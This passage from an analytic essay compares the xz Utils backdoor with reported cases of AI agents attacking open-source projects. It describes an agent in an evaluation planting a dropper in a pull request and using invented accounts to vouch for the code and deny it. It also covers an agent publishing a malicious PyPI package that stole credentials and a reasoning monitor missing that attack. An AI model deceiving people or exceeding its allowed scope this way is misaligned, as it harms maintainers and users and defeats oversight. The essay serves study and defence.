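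Kokkonis and colleagues reply that hiding a backdoor in code that testing never reaches may draw attention, because coverage reports show which code went untested. That holds for source code, but Jia Tan's backdoor arrived already compiled and would not have been in the builds that Google's service tested.

### Identity checks and the July 2025 summit

Debian requires its own package maintainers to meet others in person and show proof of identity before it accepts their keys. But this did not protect Debian from Jia Tan, who worked upstream and never needed a Debian key. Lins and colleagues suggest that projects could ask for digital proof of identity when they promote someone to maintainer, perhaps using the European Union's online identity system.

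This would have been a real obstacle for an invented person, but an intelligence service, if one was responsible, could have supplied convincing identity documents or recruited someone with genuine ones. Lins and colleagues also mention theft, bribery and extortion. Much of the burden would fall on honest people, especially those who write privacy software in countries where that is dangerous.

The government officials at the summit disagreed about how much maintainers' identities should matter. Some favored a "zero-trust" approach to open-source software and said that some organizations were already checking the identity of every maintainer. They worried about foreign influence and invented personas, and raised the possibility of banning software where authorities found such influence.

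Others preferred partial trust. They argued that buyers of commercial software know the company but cannot see how the software works, while users of open-source software may not know who the developers are but can see their work and judge their reputation. They regarded identity checks as contrary to the nature of open source.

The meeting was small, and the rules did not allow the summit report to name speakers or agencies, so these are individual opinions and not US policy. The xz case is difficult for both sides. Jia Tan had an excellent reputation based on work that anyone could inspect. But Jia Tan added the script during the one step that nobody else could see, making the archive on a private computer. Partial trust would have been safer if the whole process had been visible.

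Participants also found intent hard to prove, but thought people were better at recognizing obfuscated code than at working out what it did. A rule against obfuscated build code would have given a reviewer grounds to reject Jia Tan's script without accusing anyone.

### Paid maintainers

Paying Collin might have broken the chain at the beginning. Lins and colleagues argue that maintainers with a secure income have more time for review, are less likely to pass sensitive tasks to people they cannot fully trust, and cost more to bribe. *Closing the Chain* found that none of the ten frameworks included a recommendation that organizations help sustain the open-source software they use. The team that had combined the frameworks into one list agreed to add one.

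Paying a second experienced developer to review changes and releases would have addressed the problem more directly than paying Collin a salary. A salary could have let him work fewer hours elsewhere, but he was also unwell and had long wanted a co-maintainer, so he might still have welcomed Jia Tan.

Some companies and foundations pay for this kind of work. The summit's participants praised Alpha-Omega, an industry-funded security project, for its work with Apache Airflow, a program for scheduling computing tasks. But they noted that some small projects do not want new security practices, and a company may not know that it depends on such projects.

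### Limits on permission and limits on authority

Signatures, account security and identity checks concern permission. They help establish who has a right and whether that person was the one who used it. They are valuable against someone who steals a maintainer's access, but they do not reduce what a legitimate maintainer can bring about.

Keeping liblzma out of sshd, isolating it in a separate process, and hiding test files from the compiler all limit authority. Building from the repository does too, because a maintainer can still publish releases but can no longer use them to give packagers code that isn't in the public repository.

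A two-person rule takes away the permission to publish alone. It limits authority only if the second person is independent and would refuse a bad release, so, like Miller's tighter bound, it depends on an assumption about behavior. Paying maintainers and watching for unusual behavior don't directly limit permission or authority, but they can affect whether someone like Jia Tan gets a permission.

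But each limit on authority blocks only some routes. Debian's and Fedora's package installers also use xz code, and they have full control of the machine while they install software. If a distribution had only removed liblzma from sshd, whoever published xz Utils would still have had a great deal of authority.

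## An AI agent's attempt on an open-source project in July 2026

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a small open-source project by offering a bug fix and inventing people to support it. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, running programs and using websites. The agent was Claude Mythos 5, made by the American company Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well it could break into computer networks, but nobody had told it to attack anyone outside the test.

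### The test and the count

AISI runs these tests on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data called the flag. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff ran seven models a total of 122 times while comparing a new range with an existing one. Mythos 5 was used in 43 of the runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 35.

AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the filters that the developers normally use to block dangerous cyber activity, to measure the most that the models could do. The agents worked on virtual machines separate from AISI's other systems. None of them tried to break out, but their internet access already let them reach systems outside AISI.

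AISI found 19 actions that went beyond the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them across nine runs, about one in five of its attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also gives nine runs for Mythos 5. Most of the actions belonged to one long effort by one agent, so they were not 19 separate incidents. A few involved cooperation between agents. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

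### The pull request and the invented reviewer

In the most serious run, the agent first tried permitted methods and failed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It then searched GitHub for words connected with the exercise and chose myNetwork, a project whose developer had nothing to do with AISI. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* attributes part of the mistake to the developer's email address, which used a domain that the agent had also seen in the range's network records. But the domain belonged to a mail provider, so any of its customers would have matched.

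The agent opened a pull request that it presented as a fix for a crash. The change also contained a dropper, which is code that fetches another program and runs it. If the maintainer had accepted the pull request, the dropper could have run on the computer of anyone who used the new version.

Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, describes a diagram of the main events in AISI's technical report. The agent wrote that it had reviewed the change itself and thought it was ready to merge. It emailed two maintainers under invented names. It also left a fake automated notice for the next AI agent to read, saying that someone had approved the pull request when nobody had. The notice could have worked only if the maintainer used an AI assistant that had permission to merge code and believed the notice.

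Accounts differ on who noticed the malicious code first. AISI's public summary credits a maintainer with catching it, but the diagram in the technical report shows an outsider, "PERSON_C", warning everyone that the pull request contained malware. SC Media identifies this person as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas. The maintainer closed the pull request after Demir's warning and confirmed that it contained a dropper.

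The agent replied to Demir, "Nothing in my PR downloads or executes anything." It then had a second account join the discussion. According to a summary of its reasoning, the agent planned to delay that account's comment by a few minutes "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The second account claimed to be a myNetwork user who had read the code and found no malware, and the first account thanked it for the "independent verification".

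When the denial failed, the agent said it had left the code in by accident after private testing. XenoSpectrum reports that the agent pretended to correct the mistake while trying to add the malicious part again.

Demir did not know that he was arguing with an AI agent. He told Reuters that replies from two accounts had made him doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that he had been right. The code worked once, during this test, and briefly gave the agent access to the isolated environment. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

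According to XenoSpectrum, the agent kept trying until it reached the limit on how much text it could process. AISI learned of the attack on 28 July, when its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within an hour, they stopped every run and isolated the machines. They found the attack through general security monitoring, because AISI had no system designed to watch the agents as they worked.

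Anthropic later examined the other eight Mythos 5 runs. In six, the model had repeatedly guessed the password of the evaluation computer, and in five it had expected an AI to review its code and tried to plant instructions to influence the review. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the conduct towards the maintainer "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic considered it about as serious as Mythos 5's publication of a malicious package in a separate test.

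### How much the test conditions explain

AISI accepts that its design choices enabled the behavior "to some degree". Willison goes further and found it entirely unsurprising that the agents had attacked real targets, given the open connection and the disabled filters. AISI had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and says it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

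The instructions did little to close the gap between the agents' permission and their authority. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet. The task listed some addresses as off limits, but these were parts of the exercise network. The general instructions encouraged the agents to keep trying if a first approach failed. AISI had not thought it clearly necessary to forbid deceiving strangers, since developers train these models to behave acceptably. In the terms used for Jia Tan, AISI gave the agents permission to use the internet, intending them to download tools, but the same connection also gave them whatever authority they could get by writing to people.

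Some runs also had the wrong instructions. Staff had given agents on the newer, harder range the instructions for the older one, which barred them from a network they needed for the intended solution. According to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network in seven of its ten runs with this fault. (These are not the same ten runs as those with unsanctioned actions on the internet.) An agent that can find no permitted solution has more reason to try a forbidden one. But AISI found that agents also went beyond the test in some runs with correct instructions, so the mistake cannot explain every case.

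AISI warns that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and cannot say how likely they would be elsewhere. It has scanned about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behavior, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI also paused its riskiest cyber tests, and that by 1 October it had restricted internet access, added live monitoring and resumed most of its work.

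### Whether the agent took its targets for real people

In its notes, the agent had called the people it was writing to "personas". If it sincerely believed they were characters in the exercise, it was mistaken about the facts, and better information should have stopped it. AISI and Anthropic investigated this, shared the records and discussed their findings, but published separate analyses on 23 October 2026.

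In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested the idea for AISI by changing what the agent knew. A long task produces more text than a model can handle at once, so the software running it periodically replaces the earlier record with a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers took the summary from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious change. They replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones and added up to 16 clarifications. For example, they added that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, and that nothing in the range used the project's releases, so the attack could not lead to the flag.

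They used each edited summary in two tests. In the first, the model resumed its task for up to 50 turns while another AI model invented the responses of GitHub and other services, so nothing reached the internet. In the second, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. They ran the first test 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to 16, for a total of 225 runs per model. They counted a run as continuing the attack if the model harmed the maintainer, tried to, or prepared to.

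With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it still continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which said that the maintainers were real people outside the exercise. Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

These runs all began in the middle of an attack, and the edited summaries still listed the attack among the next steps. The model therefore had conflicting guidance, partly from its own earlier plans. Järviniemi and colleagues also note that such limits would usually come from the user or the system's instructions rather than a summary. This may have made Mythos 5 look more likely to persist than it would be at the start of a task. It does not explain why the model answered correctly about harm when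 asked and then acted contrary to its answer.

Mythos 5's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. The researchers listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered plainly invalid. The most common, at 90%, was that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, which supposedly showed that an AI was playing the maintainer. Human programmers who use Claude have such files too. Other arguments were circular. Mythos 5 argued that a fair exercise would never depend on attacking a stranger, so the maintainer could not be a real stranger. It also cited the project's close match to the theme of the exercise, although it had found the project by searching for that theme.

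All of these invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas random errors should sometimes have supported the opposite. Mythos 5 also made more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a general lack of ability probably wasn't the cause. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task. They call their evidence for this cause indirect because they do not know the details of how Anthropic trained the model.

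Another result supports the researchers' description of the behavior, whatever its cause. When they questioned Mythos 5 after each turn of an attack, it became more likely over time to say the maintainer was simulated. But another model judged what the agent had seen in those 25 runs. It found evidence against any link with the exercise in 18 runs, no evidence in six, and evidence for a link in one.

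In this experiment, the models reasoned explicitly about harm to real people or systems in between 11% and 57% of the runs where they attacked, depending on the model. In one of those runs, Mythos 5 noted that it was on public GitHub and should be careful, then added "but this is presumably staged".

### How other models behaved

Other models also showed the gap between answers and actions found in Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in circumstances where they said it would harm real people. The seventh, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, did not attack. The result depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models, all from Anthropic.

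AISI also built 100 fictional hacking exercises to test whether the July attack was an isolated event. In each, the agent received a summary of failed attempts to reach a permitted target, and the researchers checked whether it would attack an unrelated software project instead. Another AI model again simulated the environment.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main kind of reason for stopping short |
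|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
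| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

The last column shows why some of the low figures might have been higher under other conditions. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mainly because it ran into difficulties or expected to, so it might deliver one where attacking was easier. Opus 4.8 reached its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs, and its rate might have been higher if it had been able to continue.

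GPT-6 Astra's result is the hardest to interpret. In 89% of its runs, the model correctly wrote that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported that the model attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, whatever the model thought of its surroundings.

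Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers take bad behavior seriously even when a model says it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 had said it was in one in July, when the people involved were real. OpenAI has also found signs of this belief in 0.76% of its internal traffic from models doing ordinary work.

### Where AISI and Anthropic disagree

Both organizations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared and that newer models did much better, but they disagree about why. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given.

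AISI does not rule this out, but it thinks the newer models may have behaved well because they recognized the test. Mythos 5 considered the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while Anthropic's later models considered it much more often. It is hard to tell from simulated exercises whether a model that behaves well when it suspects a test would also behave well when it does not.

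AISI's doubt seems justified given the evidence it had. Unlike AISI, Anthropic knows how it changed the training, but it also has an interest in the more flattering explanation. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, has agreed to review the incident and is receiving the records.

XenoSpectrum also reports from the analyses that recognizing the harm early made an attack less likely, but attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. This fits the results of AISI's two experiments. Mythos 5 continued every time when researchers placed it in the middle of an attack with all 16 clarifications, but it delivered malicious code in 60% of the runs where it had to begin one.

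### Comparison with the xz backdoor

| Point | xz Utils | The July 2026 attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | About two and a half years | About 34.5 hours for the main attempt |
| Trust earned | Hundreds of sound commits and several clean releases | Almost none; a new account offering one fix |
| Personas | Kumar and probably Ens urged Collin to share control; Hans Jansen sent code and asked Debian to take the release | A second GitHub account vouched for the code, and invented people emailed maintainers |
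| Permission held | Commit access and the right to publish releases | None over the project |
| Point of failure | After distributions had shipped the code | Before the maintainer accepted it |
| Intent | A way into other people's servers, for an unknown purpose | Completing an exercise that AISI had set |

The agent skipped earning trust, the stage that took Jia Tan longest, and put its first fix and its malicious code in the same pull request. It tried to build trust only after Demir had accused it, when people were already looking closely.

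The invented people also served different purposes. Kumar complained about delay, which Collin could not disprove by running a program, whereas the agent's second account claimed that a particular piece of code was harmless, which Demir could test. Even so, one supporting comment was enough to make a careful reader doubt what he had seen. The comment took the agent a few minutes, while the pressure on Collin had lasted two months.

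Jia Tan had permission to publish releases, and so could hide the build script in a release archive. Without that permission, the agent had to put its whole change in a pull request, where anyone could read and test it. The agent also had no track record to support its story about leftover test code, whereas Jia Tan had one when explaining away the Valgrind errors.

In both cases, an outsider who had no duty to look for the code found it. But Freund was already running the backdoor, while Demir was reading a change that the maintainer had not yet accepted. The backdoor could also have done far more damage, because a great many servers load liblzma. myNetwork was a small personal project, and getting into it would not have helped the agent reach the flag.

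The intentions are harder to compare. The backdoor's private key shows that whoever was behind Jia Tan wanted exclusive access. AISI concludes that its agent was trying to solve the challenge and used deception along the way. The agent certainly planned the timing of the second account's comment to mislead readers, though it is unclear how far it believed they were real people. A human attacker who only wanted the flag would have had no reason to continue after learning that nothing in the exercise used the project's software. But Mythos 5 continued in all 25 of the re-runs in which its summary contained that fact and the other 15 clarifications.

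## What changes when contributors and reviewers are AI agents

The agent in the July 2026 attack skipped the years of useful work that earned Jia Tan a place at xz Utils. Another attacker could keep to Jia Tan's timetable but have agents do that work and pose as the complaining users. Nobody is known to have done this. How much easier agents would make such an attack depends on which parts of the xz campaign took the most time and effort, and which of those parts agents could do instead.

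### The labour of useful patches

Patches now take very little effort to write. Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub figures in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That came to 110 million that month. Many of these must come from developers using agents on their own projects, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents contribute to strangers' projects.

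*AIDev* (2026), a research dataset, lists 932,791 pull requests by coding agents in 116,211 repositories. Fewer than 4% of those pull requests went to repositories with more than 100 GitHub stars, a rough sign of popularity.

Projects accept pull requests from some AI agents far more often than from others. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found that projects accepted 83% of pull requests from OpenAI's Codex and 45% of those from GitHub's Copilot. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects rejected 46% of 3,225 bug fixes by four agents other than Codex. A newcomer would probably do worse than these averages, because some of the agents were working for people the project already knew. Even those people have less success when they use an agent. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a comparison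 in which projects merged pull requests made with Claude Code less often than the same developers' own work.

Documentation had the highest acceptance rates, up to 92% for Codex. Much of Jia Tan's work was of this kind, and this is the part of the xz campaign an agent could most easily take over.

The programmer Miguel de Icaza estimates in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026) that about 80% of the pull requests to SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, now involve AI. The fixes have also improved over the past year, from plainly wrong to roughly right.

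At least one AI agent has already built a contribution record quickly. Apostol reports in *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* that an account called Kai Gritun opened more than 100 pull requests in two weeks. Several well-known projects, including the development tool Nx, merged its code. The account did not tell them it was an AI. It then emailed maintainers to offer paid services, citing the merged work as a reference. According to a news report copied on longform.social, the security company Socket called this "reputation farming" and noted that the code was harmless and had passed human review.

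People padded their contribution records before these agents existed. *Reputation Farming Using Closed Github Issues / PRs* (Solar Designer, June 2024) discussed a warning about accounts that commented on, or approved, issues and pull requests that projects had already closed. This took no programming, but a careful maintainer would not have counted it as work. Kai Gritun's record, by contrast, consisted of real fixes.

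Getting a maintainer's attention is no easier now that agents can write contributions. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) points out that a pull request now takes seconds to produce but as long as before to review. OpenClaw, a popular program for running AI agents, is an extreme case. Greptile's *A statistical study of PRs opened on openclaw/openclaw* reports that the project went from two pull requests a week in December to 3,400 a week in February, while the share merged fell from about 48% to under 9.3%. One contributor sent 106 in a day. (Greptile sells code review, so it has an interest in the problem.) By contrast, hardly anyone else was offering to help Collin when Jia Tan wrote to him in 2021.

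### Personas, patience and the age of an account

One person could have written all the known emails from Kumar and Ens in an afternoon, so using agents to write them would have saved little work. Agents could, however, give such personas a history. Much of the evidence that Kumar and Ens were invented is that their addresses appeared nowhere else. An agent could post ordinary questions and bug reports from an account for a year before complaining about anything, and the account would then no longer look suspicious for lack of other activity.

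An agent's patience is harder to judge. Agents don't get bored, but the recorded episodes are short. The main attempt in July 2026 lasted 34.5 hours, and Kai Gritun's burst of pull requests lasted two weeks. A campaign lasting years would need software that keeps restarting the agent, notes that preserve its purpose, and someone to pay for it. A willing operator could easily arrange all of this. Getting an agent to hold back may be difficult, since the July agent did not wait at all, but a human operator could decide when to attack and use agents only for the routine work.

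Some of GitHub's new limits on contributors, described below, exempt accounts above a certain age. An attacker can't fake an account's age, but can wait. Jia Tan's GitHub account was already nine months old when the first patch reached xz Utils, and three years old when the backdoor did. An attacker could open a hundred accounts today and have agents keep them lightly active, without waiting any longer than for one account. Attackers can also steal an old account, as they did from Josh Junon at npm.

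### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python charting library matplotlib, closed a pull request from an account called MJ Rathbun. The account was the persona of an AI agent running on OpenClaw (also reported by Mossdorf in *WTF*). The agent replied with a link to its blog post about Shambaugh's "gatekeeping" and told him to "Judge the code, not the coder" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Shambaugh called himself the target of an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper".

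It is uncertain how autonomously the agent acted. Its operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published the operator's account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on The Shamblog. The operator described the project as a social experiment and denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's instructions called it a "scientific programming God" and included the line "Don't stand down", but did not tell it to harm anyone.

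The agent's activity on GitHub partly supports this account. The Shamblog reports that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack about eight hours in. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that it had acted without direction, a 20% chance that an operator had ordered or approved the post, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. These are one person's estimates, and nobody can check what an anonymous operator says.

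The attack did not get the code accepted. Unlike Kumar, who complained on behalf of somebody else's patch, the agent openly argued for its own, so any reader could see what it stood to gain. Shambaugh also knew from the start that the author was an AI, had used such agents himself, and had time to publish a reply the same day. He doubted that the next people to face this would be as well prepared. Collin, who was unwell and working mostly alone, would have been a much easier target for the same post.

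### A malicious package that nobody had to approve

In a separate test, Claude Mythos 5 ran code on strangers' machines without persuading anyone. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a hacking exercise, built by the company Irregular, in which the model had to find a hidden piece of data at a fictional firm. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a mistake in the setup.

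During the exercise, the model found a document with instructions for the firm's new programmers to install a package from PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. The package did not exist, and the model reasoned that if it published one under that name, the firm's computers would install it.

The model had more trouble getting a PyPI account than writing the code. PyPI required an email address, and the email provider required a phone number. The model looked for a free number, then tried and failed to get money for one, and finally found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. Requirements like these are the main remaining obstacle to creating a new persona, and in this case they only slowed the model down.

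The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's automatic checks removed it. In that time, 15 real systems installed and ran it. One was a scanner at a security company that routinely installs new packages to look for malware. The hidden code sent the company's credentials to the model, which used them to get into one of the company's databases. According to Anthropic, the model had no prior information that the company existed.

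PyPI lets anyone register and publish under an unused name, and Mythos 5 needed no other permission. Its authority came from machines that install new packages without checking who wrote them. But an unknown package reaches few other machines. Jia Tan's code went to distributions under a trusted project's name and stayed there for weeks, while the PyPI package was available for an hour and reached only the machines that happened to be checking for new packages then.

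Early on, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026. Anthropic at first described the incident as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but later withdrew that judgement and blamed biased reasoning and recklessness.

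### What AI reviewers catch

If agents can write a hundred patches, they can also read a hundred. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, measured how well they do it. They gave six models 247 source files with a known vulnerability and 250 files in which developers had fixed one, and asked of each file whether it was vulnerable:

| Model | Vulnerable files flagged | Fixed files flagged |
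|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 95.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 96.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 68.4% |

Most of these models flagged most of the vulnerable files (first column), but they also flagged so many fixed files (second column) that they did little better than a reviewer that flagged every file. Some of the fixed files may have had other, real defects, so some of those flags may be correct. But many flags in the first column were right only by luck. Even Opus 4.5, the best of the six, gave a wrong explanation 46% of the time when it flagged a vulnerable file. Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that a pull request's description can sway an AI reviewer, and that withholding it restored detection.

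All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones now exist. The vulnerabilities were also ordinary mistakes, and finding a deliberate backdoor is a different task. The software company Quesma and security researcher Michał Kowalczyk tested that task by hiding backdoors in compiled programs of about 40 megabytes and giving AI models tools to take the programs apart. In Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, Claude Opus 4.6 found 49% of the backdoors, which was the best score when Quesma announced the test and ranks second in a later table of 26 models. Quesma had not expected the models to find any. Opus 4.6 also frequently flagged safe software as dangerous, according to the company's press release, which gives no rate.

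Finding half of the backdoors is much better than finding none, which is the alternative when no person is going to disassemble the library. It is unclear whether a model would have found the xz backdoor, but it would not have had to start with the compiled code. Explaining how the altered build script differed from Gnulib's original is a far easier problem than the one Quesma set, though a packager would have had to think of asking a model to do it.

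False alarms matter because maintainers have to read them. Lily, the automated testing tool, raised far fewer. Kokkonis and colleagues report that it always narrowed the suspicious code to under a dozen lines, even when a release had changed millions. A model that reads code could complement Lily because it does not have to trigger a backdoor to find one.

Models can also assess how a project is run. *An LLM-based Quantitative Framework for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks* (2025) used them to rate 66 important Debian packages for risks such as irregular promotions to committer and too little review. Jia Tan's promotion might well have scored badly for too little review, but so would almost any honest volunteer's promotion in a one-person project.

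An AI that supervises another AI can also accept the other's explanations too readily. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and found that it would have missed the PyPI attack. Mythos 5 repeatedly stated in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, and the monitor accepted this, much as Jones had accepted Jia Tan's explanation of the Valgrind errors.

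### How maintainers have responded

Most of the new rules deal with volume. In February 2026, GitHub began letting projects turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, people the project has already added (GitHub, *New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). In June, it added a limit on how many pull requests one person can have open. *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* (Moraes and Wolf, 2026) presents this limit as a way to manage the load.

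Projects can exempt people they trust from this limit by name, which amounts to a simple vouching system. Since 28 October they can also exempt accounts automatically, by age or by the number of pull requests the project has merged. The test based on merged pull requests is the weaker of the two against a patient attacker, because agents have made small useful fixes easy to produce. But an exemption only lets someone send more, and a maintainer still decides what to merge.

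Other projects have rules about AI itself. Toomore Chiang's column *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (2026) reports that 24 of the 221 projects in the catalogue Open Source Says No ban AI-generated contributions. Most of the rest accept them on conditions, such as disclosure or human review. The catalogue quotes each rule. The browser engine Servo bans any content from language models, while the search engine Meilisearch applies its ban to outside contributions.

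Disclosure of AI use depends on the honesty of the people it is meant to catch. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined pull requests that maintainers had flagged as low-quality AI output and found that 14% of the contributors had disclosed using AI. Maintainers often gave no reason for the label, and some said only that the work looked like AI. The sample includes only cases that maintainers noticed, so it would miss an agent that writes good patches and does not disclose that it is an AI.

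Chiang argues that restricting outside contributions reduces their volume but does not solve the problem of trust, because the malicious xz releases came from an account that the project already trusted. That seems right, since none of these settings would have applied to Jia Tan after 2022. They might have mattered in 2021, when accepting code only from collaborators would have blocked Jia Tan's first patch, but also patches from every honest newcomer.

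Some projects now use their own agents to do the work. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes several that refuse outside pull requests, including Flue and the drawing tool tldraw. Bluefin, a Linux desktop, uses agents but keeps people in the process. Its founder, Jorge Castro, says in *You will be busier by a lot* (Biberovic, 2026) that five agents and two humans review each change before it reaches him. Bluefin has also created a role for people who may label issues but not approve code. Newcomers still have to earn the right to review, and Castro says having an agent doesn't help them earn it faster.

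### Whether the xz precedent carries over

The best argument that it does is about numbers. Jia Tan's operators put years into one project, and lost everything when Freund found the backdoor. If agents do most of the work, the same people could approach many projects at once. Suppose each attempt has a probability p of ending in control of a project's releases, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is then

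1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. The 1% is invented for illustration, and real attempts would not be fully independent, since one exposed account could lead investigators to the others. But the attacker can choose the targets, and many small libraries have one tired maintainer and no budget for five reviewing agents. Maintainers of much larger projects have already merged good code from Kai Gritun, an AI agent that did not disclose that it was one.

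The case against using the xz story to understand AI agents starts from how agents usually get their access. Jia Tan needed fourteen months to go from a first patch to commit access. At projects like those MacManus describes, the maintainers bring the agents in themselves and give them inside access from the first day. A person still does the merging, but a developer who lets an agent merge as well has given it commit access without any campaign on its part. For anyone worried about what such an agent might do, examining what it can reach is more useful than studying how Jia Tan won Collin over.

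Agents may also remove a maintainer's need for the kind of help Jia Tan gave. Collin wanted help, and only Jia Tan seriously offered it. Today he could assign the tests, documentation and faster decoder to an agent, and would have less reason to share control with a stranger. Castro's experience suggests that agents only partly remove this need. He says work that once took six months now takes six hours, but maintainers will be "busier by a lot" because somebody has to review it all. A maintainer in that position might want a trustworthy human reviewer even more than Collin did.

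The agents' own behavior is another reason to doubt a close parallel with the xz attack. Kai Gritun was looking for paid work, MJ Rathbun wanted a patch merged, and Mythos 5 was looking for the answer to an exercise. None of them is known to have sought lasting control of a project, and the two that met resistance escalated within hours. The xz attack therefore seems to be a good guide to what people could do with agents, but so far it poorly predicts what agents do on their own.

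Inside agents bring back one part of the xz story because they act on what outsiders write. Castro points an agent at Bluefin's whole chat server to extract bug reports, and also feeds it hostile Reddit threads. A stranger who posts there has no permission over Bluefin's code, but an agent with some permission may turn the post into a proposed change. In Miller's example, the stranger would be Bob and the agent would be Alice. Closing pull requests keeps out strangers' patches but doesn't stop agents from proposing changes based on their posts. At Bluefin, such a change goes to two human reviewers and then to Castro, who has about 300 reviews waiting on any given day.
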